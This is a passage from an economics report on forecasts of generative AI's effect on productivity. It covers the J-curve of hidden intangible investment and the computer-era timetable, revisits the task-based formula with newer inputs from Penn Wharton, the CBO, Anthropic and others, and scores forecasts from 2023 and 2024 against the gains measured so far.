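| True productivity, per hour | $100 | $110 | $110 |

In year 1, measured productivity falls by 1% because the statistics leave out $11,000 worth of new procedures. In year 2 it jumps by 23%. The firm really does produce $122 an hour that year, but $12 of it comes from procedures it paid for the year before. Statisticians would treat a machine's contribution as capital input, but they don't know about the procedures, so they credit the $12 to TFP. On a chart, measured TFP dips and then rises above the true figure, roughly in the shape of a J.

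For the whole economy, the economists' equation amounts to:

TFP growth missed = hidden investment per dollar of visible investment × visible investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

If each dollar of AI equipment comes with $2 of hidden investment, the equipment makes up 1% of output, and investment grows 30 percentage points faster than the stock of equipment, official figures understate TFP growth by 2 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points a year. They overstate it when investment grows more slowly than the stock. The error disappears when the two grow at the same rate, even if firms are still investing heavily. Research and development had almost reached that point, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found hardly any J-curve there, but they found a large one for software.

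In a later version, they estimated that true US TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. These large corrections depend on share prices. When the stock market values a company at more than its visible assets, the method attributes the difference to hidden investment and the cost of installing new equipment. An earlier study had found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer capital, and the economists used $10 for software and hardware in their main calculations. If investors are too optimistic about a technology, the method will overestimate hidden investment.

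The correction also did not explain the slow growth that followed the computer boom. In the 2018 draft, official annual TFP growth was 1.2 percentage points lower in 2005–2017 than in 1995–2004. With hidden investment included, the gap was 1.7 points, because the correction raised growth more in the boom years than in the slow ones. The economists assumed a constant ratio of hidden to visible investment, and a rising ratio would have made the slowdown smaller.

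Some of the dip is a real loss of output. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, which mostly cover predictive AI from before ChatGPT. TFP was 1.3% lower for each standard deviation of additional AI use. Plants with more AI also held more unfinished goods and cut jobs, which suggests production was disrupted. At older plants, about half of the loss was linked to abandoning management practices that had worked well.

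Early adopters later grew faster on average, as the J-curve predicts. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. But this comparison includes only businesses that survived, so it may overstate the later gains a new adopter should expect.

### A timetable from the computer era

In July 2026 the Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated that investment in information and communications technology slightly reduced productivity growth for the first four years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). Productivity gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year twelve.

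According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the 0.6 points are the effect of a 1-point rise in an industry's technology investment relative to its capital stock, so they are not a national forecast. By the same relationship, a half-point rise would imply a peak of 0.3 points.

Lichtenberg starts the timetable at ChatGPT's release in 2022, which puts the first clear gains around 2030 and the peak around 2034. But Peng's estimates measure the delay from when an industry increases its investment. For an industry that began investing heavily in 2025, the dates would be 2033 and 2037. Firms built up their investment gradually during the 1980s, which helps explain why the national boom came 15 years after the personal computer. All four projected dates for AI are later than 2027, when Goldman forecast in 2023 that a measurable effect would begin.

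Peng also estimated that each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of complementary investment, about two-thirds of it for software and databases and the rest for reorganizing work. Spending on reorganization didn't rise sharply until the mid-1990s. The industries that eventually gained most were those that spent most on redesigning their work, not necessarily the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware. The delay therefore depended partly on firms' choices, and reorganizing sooner might shorten it.

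The $10 ratio in the J-curve paper implies $9 of hidden value per dollar, far more than the $1.70. The $1.70 is a minimum, but some of it is not hidden, because national accounts already count much software as investment. The size of the J-curve depends heavily on which ratio is more accurate for AI.

### How much the statistics could be missing

A survey by the Atlanta Fed, cited in Peng's study, implies that American firms will spend about $280 billion, a little under 1% of GDP, on AI-related intangible investment in 2026. If statisticians missed all of this investment, and firms had spent nothing on it in 2022, official figures would have understated growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

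An error that size could hide a gain as small as Acemoglu's, but not one close to Goldman's 1.5 points a year. The true error could be larger if the new procedures are worth much more than they cost, or if the survey missed time that employees spend learning on their own. But at $9 of hidden investment per dollar of equipment, even $100 billion of AI equipment would come with $900 billion of hidden investment, more than three times what the survey found. For the optimistic forecasts to be right, most of the gains must therefore be still to come, rather than already here but uncounted.

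Peng's data also show that AI hardware investment is rising faster than computer investment did at the same stage, while investment in reorganizing work appears to be rising more slowly. This weakens the claim that a J-curve is hiding large gains today, because firms can't be losing much measured output to reorganization they haven't begun. The slower investment in reorganization also suggests that the payoff may be further away.

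### What would count against the argument

Productivity can be flat whether a technology's gains are delayed or it has failed, so economists can instead check whether firms are making complementary investments, such as developing new processes and skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose this as a test of whether a technology is general-purpose, meaning that most industries use it, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions. If firms buy a lot of AI but make few of these investments, there is little reason to expect productivity to surge later.

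The firms that reorganized early should also improve on their own past performance. Peng expects the first signs in information, professional services, insurance and finance, but these industries were already improving quickly, so Peng would count only gains beyond their existing trends. If firms that redesigned their work around AI in 2024 and 2025 still show no such gains by the early 2030s, the comparison with computers will have failed, because its own timetable puts the gains before then. Gains that appear only among companies selling AI would also count against the comparison, since the argument is that firms benefit by reorganizing to use AI.

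The J-curve can explain weak growth as investment and strong growth as harvest, so it makes no prediction unless its supporters say in advance when one should give way to the other. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that the US was entering the curve's "harvest phase", but cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm this (Fortune, 2026). That was a little over three years after ChatGPT's release, when Peng's timetable still predicts a small drag. Both could be right if AI is spreading much faster than computers did.

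### Why one or two precedents are weak evidence

The length of the historical delay is uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes 25 slow years before the computer boom of 1995, while Peng counts 15 years from the introduction of the personal computer. For electricity, the delay was 30 or 40 years from the first electric motors in factories. Economists choose these examples because the technologies eventually succeeded, which makes a late surge look more reliable than it is.

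Changes in the labor market also contributed to the productivity surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration to the US stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, and that these changes and electrification reinforced each other. They found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. This suggests a common cause, but that cause could include the change in the labor market as well as electrification.

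By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as fully electrified as American ones. Yet TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. The same technology can evidently produce gains of very different sizes. David and Wright attribute some of the difference to American schools and managers, and Britain also had a much worse decade for trade.

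David had made the comparison between electric motors and computers famous, but he and Wright warned against using it as a forecast. History could show that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow or when it would come. The same warning applies to AI.

### Whether AI will spread faster

Several causes of the earlier delays are weaker for AI. Computer chips and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, whereas the cost of using AI models has fallen much faster than the price of personal computers did. Most users also need no new hardware, a point made in the 2023 Brookings essay. The internet had limited value until many people had joined it, but a firm can benefit from an AI tool even if its competitors have none.

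AI may also speed up the reorganization. Two-thirds of the complementary spending in Peng's estimate went to software and databases, and AI agents can now do much of that work. If they halved its cost, the $1.70 would fall to about $1.13. Half of that new total, $0.57, would be for reorganizing people, which is probably harder to reduce. Managers would still have to decide, for example, who is responsible for mistakes made by a billing system that an agent can write in a day.

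Stephen Messer, the founder of an AI company, expects a delay of five to eight years instead of fifteen (Messer, 2026, in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*). Counted from ChatGPT's release, that means 2027 to 2030. He argues that each new technology has spread faster than the last. But companies can adopt a technology quickly and still take a long time to reorganize around it. Factories used electric motors for decades before they rearranged their machines.

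Workers may also resist AI. Lichtenberg cites a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers in which 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Two firms with a commercial interest in AI adoption ran the survey, and it is unclear what respondents counted as sabotage. Electricity supply is a more tangible constraint. Sytsma cites a projection that data centers' global electricity demand will more than double by 2030, and new power plants and transmission lines take years to build.

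Rapid progress in AI could prolong the dip. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) argue that a technology that keeps improving can raise productivity growth for longer, because each improvement makes further changes worthwhile. But each round of changes takes time away from current production. A firm that redesigned its work around chatbots in 2024 may have to do it again for agents. In the 2018 draft of the J-curve paper, the dip for software began in the 1990s and hadn't ended by 2017, because firms kept increasing their investment.

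## Forecasts remade in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, forecasters had surveys of AI use, trials with newer models and records of what people ask chatbots to do. Most kept the task formula that Acemoglu had used in 2024 and replaced some of its inputs. Their forecasts of the productivity gain over a decade still range from about 1% to 20%. In 2024 they disagreed most about how much work was exposed to AI, but the range now comes mainly from different assumptions about how much time AI will save on each task and how much of the exposed work firms will use it for.

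### Small numbers from the budget forecasters

In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group that estimates the effects of federal policies, published Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. Arnon projects that US TFP and GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 than they would be without AI, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Over a decade, Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year would add up to about ten times the 2035 figure.

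Arnon's main change was to raise the exposed share from Acemoglu's 20% to 40%. Both economists took their figures from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, which sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do: none, less than half, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, or all of it. The study scored these groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of a task. Acemoglu counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half, so he left out the whole 50% to 90% group.

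Arnon included the group and gave it a weight of 70%, the midpoint of its range. This reading fits the study's definitions better. Using the study's own scores as weights gives almost the same total, 38%. If Arnon is right, this correction alone would double Acemoglu's forecast to about 1.3%.

The other inputs hardly changed. Arnon kept the 23% profitable share from the computer vision study and put the current labor cost saving at about 25%, the rough average of seven studies. With Acemoglu's labor share, the formula gives:

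0.40 × 0.23 × 0.25 × 0.535 = 0.012, or 1.2%

Arnon then assumed that AI would improve over the coming decades, raising the saving to 40% and the share of GDP that AI affects from just under 10% to about 15%. With these figures, the same calculation gives 3.2%.

The projection also has a timetable, which the formula lacked in 2024. Arnon multiplied the long-run gain by an adoption rate based on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Between 40% and 50% of workers were using these technologies ten years after their mass-market launch, and adoption then slowed. On this path, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The contribution falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s and eventually to just under 0.04, where it stays because Arnon expects the industries that use AI most, whose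 productivity was already growing fast, to become a larger part of the economy. The Baumol effect would work in the opposite direction.

The figure for 2025 is very hard to reconcile with what workers report. Arnon explains it by saying that most businesses have yet to start using AI tools and gain experience with them. But the time savings in the Real-Time Population Survey imply a total gain of about 1.7% by mid-2026. If that estimate is right, the gain is already larger than the one Arnon projects for 2035.

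The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, expects even less. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that the CBO's forecast includes an AI boost of 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in nonfarm business over the coming decade. That would raise TFP by about 1% over ten years.

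CBO (2026) tries to place its projections in the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so it didn't intend the 0.1 points as a cautious minimum. In a passage that Quartz quotes, the agency bases its forecast on "the generative AI applications currently in production" and says that businesses usually take years to work such technologies into their processes. Slow adoption fits the history of computers. But relying on current applications is a weakness in a forecast that runs to 2036, because it gives little weight to better models.

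CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that GDP will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. The gain from AI barely shows in that figure because slower labor force growth, caused by low immigration and an aging population, offsets it. The Trump administration expects 3.0% a year, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

Dynan and colleagues also calculated what would happen if AI added 0.5 points a year on top of CBO's 0.1. GDP would be about 5% higher after ten years and 16% higher after thirty. Federal debt would be lower by 39% of GDP after thirty years, cancelling about half of the increase CBO projects. The three economists attached no probability to this scenario. They also pointed out that AI's contribution might only make up for smaller contributions from other sources, since US output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate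 for 150 years through several waves of new technology.

### Five times as fast in a conversation

In 2025 Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic studied people's conversations with Claude to estimate how much time it saved them. Using the task formula, they calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, slightly more than Goldman Sachs had forecast in 2023. Anthropic later lowered the estimate to allow for tasks that Claude failed to complete.

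The input that changed most was the saving per task, for which Acemoglu had used 27%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain in those conversations of 1.6 on a logarithmic scale, which means that people worked about five times as fast, or needed 80% less time.

Time saved in a conversation is a poor measure of time saved at work, partly because the work usually continues after the conversation ends. Suppose a market analysis takes five hours without AI. An analyst drafts it with Claude in one hour, an apparent saving of 80%, then spends another hour and a half checking the figures and adding what the company already knows about its customers. The total is two and a half hours, so the true saving is 50%.

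People also choose which tasks to bring to a chatbot. An accountant with ten tax returns might use Claude for the three it can help with. If it cuts the time for those three by 80%, the time for all ten falls by 24%. A forecaster who applied the 80% to all tax returns would overstate the saving more than threefold. METR's study of its employees' coding sessions had the same problem.

Failed attempts reduce the saving further. If a task takes an hour without AI and 12 minutes with it, but AI fails one time in three and the person then does the task alone, the average time is 12 + 20 = 32 minutes. The saving drops from 80% to 47%. Anthropic's correction for failed tasks was therefore important, but it doesn't account for time spent checking or for people's choice of tasks.

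McCrory also co-wrote the 2026 paper with four others, and it uses a much smaller time saving. It starts from log gains of 0.30 to 0.45, or 26% to 36% less time, based on field trials and leading firms. In its most extreme scenario for 2030, the gain reaches 0.80, half the figure from the conversations.

### How thirteen models became 20%

Merali found a large time saving in a randomized experiment, which is a better source. The experiment had a control group, and the researcher chose the tasks, so participants couldn't hold back work that AI did badly. They earned a fixed $15 for each acceptable piece of work, so their earnings per minute before bonuses essentially measure speed. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute.

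The 81% is an average over all thirteen models. To allow for better ones, Merali assumed that the time per task would keep falling by 8% a year, and used the fifth year to represent the whole decade:

1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.75, or 175%

With that gain, the formula becomes:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or about 20%

Besides raising the gain per task, Merali left out Acemoglu's 23% profitable share, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. That is true, but a firm has other costs, such as training staff and checking the output. If only 23% of exposed tasks were profitable, the 20% would shrink to 4.6%.

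The formula multiplies a share of costs by a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%, so 175% is also the wrong kind of number to use. Someone who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for each task. With 64% in place of 175%, the result is 7.2%. Even if AI did all the exposed work at no cost, the result would be only 11.3%. The gain could be larger if people bought much more of the work that had become cheap, but Merali's calculation keeps the mix of tasks in the economy fixed.

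The yearly trend is uncertain too. With each year of model progress, time per task fell by 10.7% for analysis and writing and by 4.8% for tasks that required several steps in other software, though the smaller drop could easily be due to chance. The participants had ordinary chatbots with few tools, so the experiment can't show how much agents would have helped with the multi-step tasks.

A result on quality is harder to fit into any forecast. Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, and expert graders marked the answers out of 7. The strongest models scored above 6, while people working with AI averaged about 4.3 whether their model was weak or strong. They improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. A better model may therefore help staff work faster without improving the quality of their work, unless they learn when to leave its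 answers unchanged.

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their paper in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute. They describe three possible paths for the US economy to 2030, called modest, substantial and extreme change, and don't assign probabilities to them. Anthropic sells AI and benefits when investors and customers expect the technology to transform the economy, so readers have reason to look closely at the paper's inputs. Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions.

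The core of the model is a version of the task formula:

TFP gain ≈ labor's share × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks done with AI × log gain per task

In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. The economists then added four things that the formula leaves out. AI may help a worker with a task or replace the worker altogether. Firms can add capital, but only at a rising cost. Office and professional workers who lose their jobs have to search for new ones, often in unfamiliar occupations. A richer economy spends more on research.

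| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
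| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The GDP gains are much larger than the TFP gains. Dividing the substantial scenario's 3.1% TFP gain by labor's share, the usual adjustment for extra capital, would give a GDP gain of only about 5%. The rest comes from automation. When AI takes over a task, computers do the work and the worker is free to do something else, so the economy uses more capital with roughly the same number of people. The capital stock is 14% larger than it would be without AI, and this accounts for about two-thirds of the GDP gain.

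The result therefore depends on how fast firms can build data centers and other equipment. If the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP would rise by 6.4% in the substantial scenario and 21% in the extreme one. With unlimited capital at today's return, the figures would be 10% and 43%.

Faster innovation contributes much less than in the 2023 Brookings essay, which Korinek coauthored. There it added a full percentage point to growth every year. In the new model, AI raises the growth of useful ideas by 0.09 points a year by 2030 in the substantial scenario and 0.35 points in the extreme one. Research spending rises only in line with GDP, and a 5% larger research budget raises growth from 1% to at most 1.05%. The model leaves out the possibility that AI research produces better AI, which in turn speeds up research, so Korinek and colleagues consider their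 figures for innovation a likely lower bound.

All three paths start from the same estimate of AI use in mid-2026. The economists estimate from how people use Claude that AI affects 14% of tasks, and they assume that workers use AI for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work in the economy. With a log gain of 0.35, AI would have raised TFP by about 0.3% so far, less than a fifth of the gain that workers' reports of saved time imply.

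By 2030 the 1.4% has to grow to 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one, a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of work hours in which people used generative AI grew by only about half between 2024 and mid-2026. At that pace it would be about two and a half times as high by 2030, slightly less growth than even the modest scenario requires.

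The survey also suggests that the starting point is too low. Its figure for mid-2026 was already 6.3% of work hours, more than the modest scenario assumes for 2030. The two measures differ, and the economists call theirs conservative because it counts assistance at half weight and ignores tasks for which people rarely use Claude. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, some outside reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed.

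The modest scenario has nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu's forecast and gives nearly the same TFP gain, but by 2030 instead of 2034. Korinek and colleagues compare the substantial scenario to the large forecasts of 2023, including Goldman's. They also put the Penn Wharton Budget Model in that group, which is puzzling because Arnon's gain of 1.5% by 2035 is smaller and later than the gain in their modest scenario.

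The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They ran each person's answers through the model, and the median result was a GDP gain of 8.6% by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ran from 3% to 19%. Nobody in the survey forecast GDP directly, and only 3,259 people answered all the questions the calculation needed. About 30% expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

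The three paths barely differ before the end of 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities, use and gains are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

### Asking experts and the public

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers who work on AI, forecasters with very good records, and the general public. Respondents forecast US economic growth and the share of adults in the labor force. They also made forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The scenario forecasts make it possible to separate what people expect AI to be able to do from what they think the economic consequences would be.

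The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual GDP growth of 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predicted 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The difference of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points would make GDP 5% to 8% larger after ten years. The difference is several times CBO's allowance for AI, although some of it may reflect other beliefs, such as those about immigration.

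In the rapid scenario, the experts expected growth of around 4% a year and a fall in the share of adults in the labor force from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or 10 million jobs, to AI. Growth of 4% would make GDP 21% to 25% larger after ten years than the usual forecasts imply, but it is far below the 15% growth at the end of Anthropic's extreme scenario. The gap exists even though the experts in Karger's survey had to imagine AI that could do physical work, while Anthropic's economists left out advances in robotics.

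The gap is too large to come from different views of what AI will be able to do. The experts may have expected slow adoption, or shortages of things that AI can't supply quickly, such as power plants and building permits. They may also have kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates because they had never seen anything like the technology the question described. A good forecasting record is of limited help here, since nobody's record covers the effects of an AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work.

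Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it was about how fast AI would improve. Suppose two economists each see a 30% chance of rapid progress, but one expects it to bring growth of 3% and the other 8%. Their overall forecasts differ by 1.5 points even though they agree about the technology. Better models alone therefore wouldn't bring the experts' forecasts together.

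## Which forecasting methods held up

No forecast from 2023 or 2024 has reached the end of its period, so it is too early for a final judgment on any of them. Two partial checks are possible at the end of 2026. The simpler one is to assume that each forecast's gain arrives evenly over its period, and compare the amount expected by now with what economists have measured. The fairer one is to use the dates that the forecasters chose. The choice matters most for Goldman Sachs. Its headline figure is far from the measured gain if the growth is assumed to be steady, but its economists never expected a measurable US effect before 2027.

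### The gain implied so far

Over the 3.75 years from the start of 2023 to the end of the third quarter of 2026, Goldman's 1.5 points a year would compound to 5.7% (1.015^3.75 − 1), and McKinsey's 0.1 to 0.6 points would compound to between 0.4% and 2.3%. For the 2024 papers, 2.75 years have passed, except for the OECD's, which was published late in the year and covers about 1.75 years so far. Acemoglu's forecast implies a gain over the 2.75 years of about 0.2% in TFP, or 0.3% in output per hour.

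Published estimates of the actual US gain run from about zero to 1.3%. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees no lift from AI in utilization-adjusted TFP (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Furman estimates half a percent. The St. Louis Fed's economists got 1.3% from the time workers say they save, and the same method gives about 1.7% for mid-2026. If firms had also installed all the extra capital that such a gain would justify, output per hour would be up by about 3%.

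Even 3% is barely half of 5.7%. National statistics also count against the steady reading, because US output per hour is only about 3% above its old trend from all causes combined. If AI alone had added 5.7%, productivity growth without it would have been only about 0.7% a year, less than half the earlier rate. Goldman's economists did not expect such a sharp slowdown. In the projections that Anstey (2023) reported for Bloomberg, US GDP growth without AI is 1.9% in both 2027 and 2034.

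| Forecast | What it measures | Gain by September 2026 at a steady rate | Authors' timetable | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues, March 2023 | US labor productivity | 5.7% | Ten years, once half of businesses have adopted | Fails at a steady rate, but not yet due |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2023 | US GDP | None | 0.1 points in 2027, 0.4 by 2034 | On course, perhaps too cautious |
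| McKinsey, June 2023 | World productivity | 0.4–2.3% | 2023 to 2040 | Fits US estimates, untested for the world |
| Baily and colleagues, 2023, level only | Productivity and output | 6.4% | None | Fails at a steady rate, otherwise untestable |
| Baily and colleagues, 2023, with innovation | Productivity and output | About 10% | None | Same |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US TFP | 0.2% | Ten-year total | Plausible, too low if workers' reports are right |
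| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, formula | US TFP | 1.9% | Ten-year total | Too high, unless workers' reports are right or gains come late |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, past booms | Productivity | 2.2–3.6% | Ten years from 2024 | Probably too high so far |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | US labor productivity | 0.7–1.6% | Ten years | Fits the middle and upper estimates |

### Scoring the forecasts on their own dates

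Goldman's economists have kept 2027 as the year they expect AI's boost to begin. In 2024 Briggs told Goldman Sachs that "our forecasts don't assume any AI boost at all before 2027" and that the bank had seen no reason to change them. In March 2025 the bank still expected the boost to start then and last into the late 2030s, according to Fortune (2025). If Furman is right that AI has already added half a percent, this forecast was slightly too cautious, though critics usually call Goldman's 1.5-point forecast too optimistic.

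Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) puts AI's net contribution to measured US GDP growth at about 0.1 percentage points, the same figure the bank had forecast for 2027. The new figure covers what AI investment adds to current spending, whereas the forecast was about workers producing more, so the match does not confirm the forecast.

The headline forecast of 1.5 points has a less definite date, because its decade starts when half of businesses have adopted AI, and surveys differ on how near that is. Briggs put the share of companies using generative AI in regular production at about 5% in 2024. The Census Bureau's figure for AI use was 18% at the end of 2025. If the two figures are comparable and adoption keeps rising at the same pace, it will reach half around 2030, and nobody can check the full forecast until about 2040. But nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's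 *The state of AI in 2026* say their organization regularly uses AI in at least one business function. By that measure the decade has already begun, and productivity gains so far are falling short of the forecast.

Other economists dropped the condition. The 2024 Bank for International Settlements paper, which took its figure of 1.5 points partly from Goldman, applied it to "the next decade" and projected that GDP would be almost 30% higher, as Cunningham reports. That assumption implies a productivity gain of 4.2% by September 2026, well above any estimate of the actual gain.

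Aghion and Bunel also wrote that if AI matched the boom from electricity, productivity growth would rise by 1.3 points a year "starting in 2024". That would have added a total of 3.6% to productivity by now. Under their weaker comparison, with information technology, the gain from the same start date would be 2.2%. Even the lower figure would make AI the main cause of the recent acceleration in US productivity, and neither Furman nor the Federal Reserve's economists believe it is.

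McKinsey's forecast started in 2023, and Furman's US estimate and all the higher ones fall within its range. This is a weak success, because the top of the range is six times the bottom. The forecast is also global, and there is much less evidence for the world as a whole than for the US. In the euro area, productivity was flat in 2023 and 2024.

Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. In June 2026 he still expected TFP gains of about 0.55% over a decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). If workers' reports are accurate, the gain is already about three times as large. Some of that gain came before 2024, when his forecast starts, but subtracting even half of the first 1.1% leaves more than 1%.

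### Which inputs were wrong

The US survey of workers offers a check on two of the inputs in Acemoglu's formula. In the second quarter of 2026, people used generative AI in 6.3% of work hours, and said that without it they would have needed extra time equal to 2.2% of all hours. For every 100 hours worked, then, the work done with AI took 6.3 hours instead of 8.5:

saving on work done with AI = 2.2 ÷ 8.5 = 26%

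share of all work done with AI = 8.5 ÷ 102.2 = 8.3%

Acemoglu's estimate of the saving was 27%, almost exactly the same. But he expected firms to use AI for only 4.6% of the economy after ten years, and by this measure they passed that share within three years.

Most forecasters underestimated how many people and firms would try AI. The OECD's economists assumed in their low case that 23% of firms would use it after ten years, and the US share was already 18% about a year after their paper appeared. However, they meant use in a firm's core business, and most use is still light. Furman guesses that perhaps 10% of firms have learned how to get large gains, while most have yet to use AI on a large scale, according to the Chinese business news article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026).

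Acemoglu and Arnon expected AI to be profitable for 23% of exposed tasks. That estimate is still untested because nobody has counted the tasks for which firms tried AI and then gave it up because it cost too much. If 40% of the economy is exposed, as Arnon argued, then using AI for 8.3% of all work means using it for about a fifth of exposed work, which is close to 23%. With Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20%, the share would be about two-fifths.

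Forecasters predicted well which tasks people would use AI for. Anthropic matched conversations with its Claude models to the 2023 exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which Acemoglu and Arnon both used, and found that 97% of use was for tasks the raters had judged feasible. This is a fairly easy test, because many of the tasks rated infeasible are physical ones that nobody would bring to a chatbot.

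The amount of exposed work is much less certain. By the same ratings, AI could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical jobs, but Anthropic's measure of actual use covered only 33%. The ratings may still be right, because people may do the remaining tasks with other companies' models or may not have tried using AI for them yet. Ratings also depend on how much credit raters give to tasks that AI can do only with extra software. *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026) finds that this choice, more than any other, changes which workers count as exposed. Acemoglu's 20% is probably too low, for the reason Arnon gave, and Aghion and Bunel's 60% is probably too high, because it measures the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks AI can do.

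**Saving per task.** The estimate of a 25% to 30% average saving has held up well. Briggs put the average gain in studies at about 25% in 2024, and in March 2026 Goldman Sachs found gains of around 30% in two areas of use, according to Fortune (2026). Trials with the newest models suggest larger savings on suitable tasks. Baily and colleagues' 30% has been too high so far because they applied it to all the work of cognitive workers, not only to the tasks done with AI.

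Forecasters were most clearly wrong about how much saved time would turn into output, and few even listed this as an input. In Acemoglu's formula, every saved hour counts as if the employer had stopped paying for it or had put it to equally good use. Goldman's economists assumed that workers would spend freed time on other productive work. But software firms produced more code without a significant increase in finished products, Korean workers took some of the time as leisure, and chatbots had no visible effect on Danish pay. Together, these findings suggest that the conversion rate has been well below 100%, though none of them gives a reliable figure.

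Adding this input to the formula shows how two errors could cancel. With the survey's figures and Acemoglu's labor share, and with half of the saved time becoming output, the gain is:

0.083 × 0.26 × 0.50 × 0.535 = 0.0058, or 0.58%

This result is close to Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66% for the whole decade, although AI use is nearly twice what he assumed and the calculation counts only half the time saved. That half is a guess, and giving more weight to better-paid workers' hours would raise the result to about 0.8%. Still, because different inputs can give similar results, a gain of 0.6% in the national statistics wouldn't prove that Acemoglu had chosen the right ones. His forecast also runs to 2034, so a gain of that size by mid-2026 would leave almost no room for further growth.

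Nearly every forecaster underestimated how capable AI would become. Goldman assumed in its baseline that AI would do moderately easy tasks, and Acemoglu held capability fixed at its 2023 level. Carollo and colleagues describe models completing increasingly long programming tasks. They also think AI already appears to be speeding up research, and cite the recent "apparent resolution" of a famous mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes.

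Better models haven't yet raised the average saving that workers report on work done with AI. In late 2024, people used AI in about 4.1% of work hours and saved 1.4% of all hours. Without AI, that work would have taken 5.5% of hours, so the saving was 1.4 ÷ 5.5, or 25%. By mid-2026 it was 26%. Almost all the growth in saved time came from people using AI for more of their work. The survey may miss some very large savings, and newer users may be less skilled, which would lower the average. But the result fits poorly with forecasts in which each better model quickly makes all its users more productive.

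Goldman's scenarios show the same mismatch between AI's capabilities and productivity. The bank expected AI that could manage only easy tasks to raise annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, which would come to 1.1% by now. AI turned out to be far more capable than that, yet the measured gain is probably no larger. Because the scenarios all started from wide adoption, this doesn't refute them, but it does suggest that limits inside firms have mattered more so far than limits of the models.

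### How each method did

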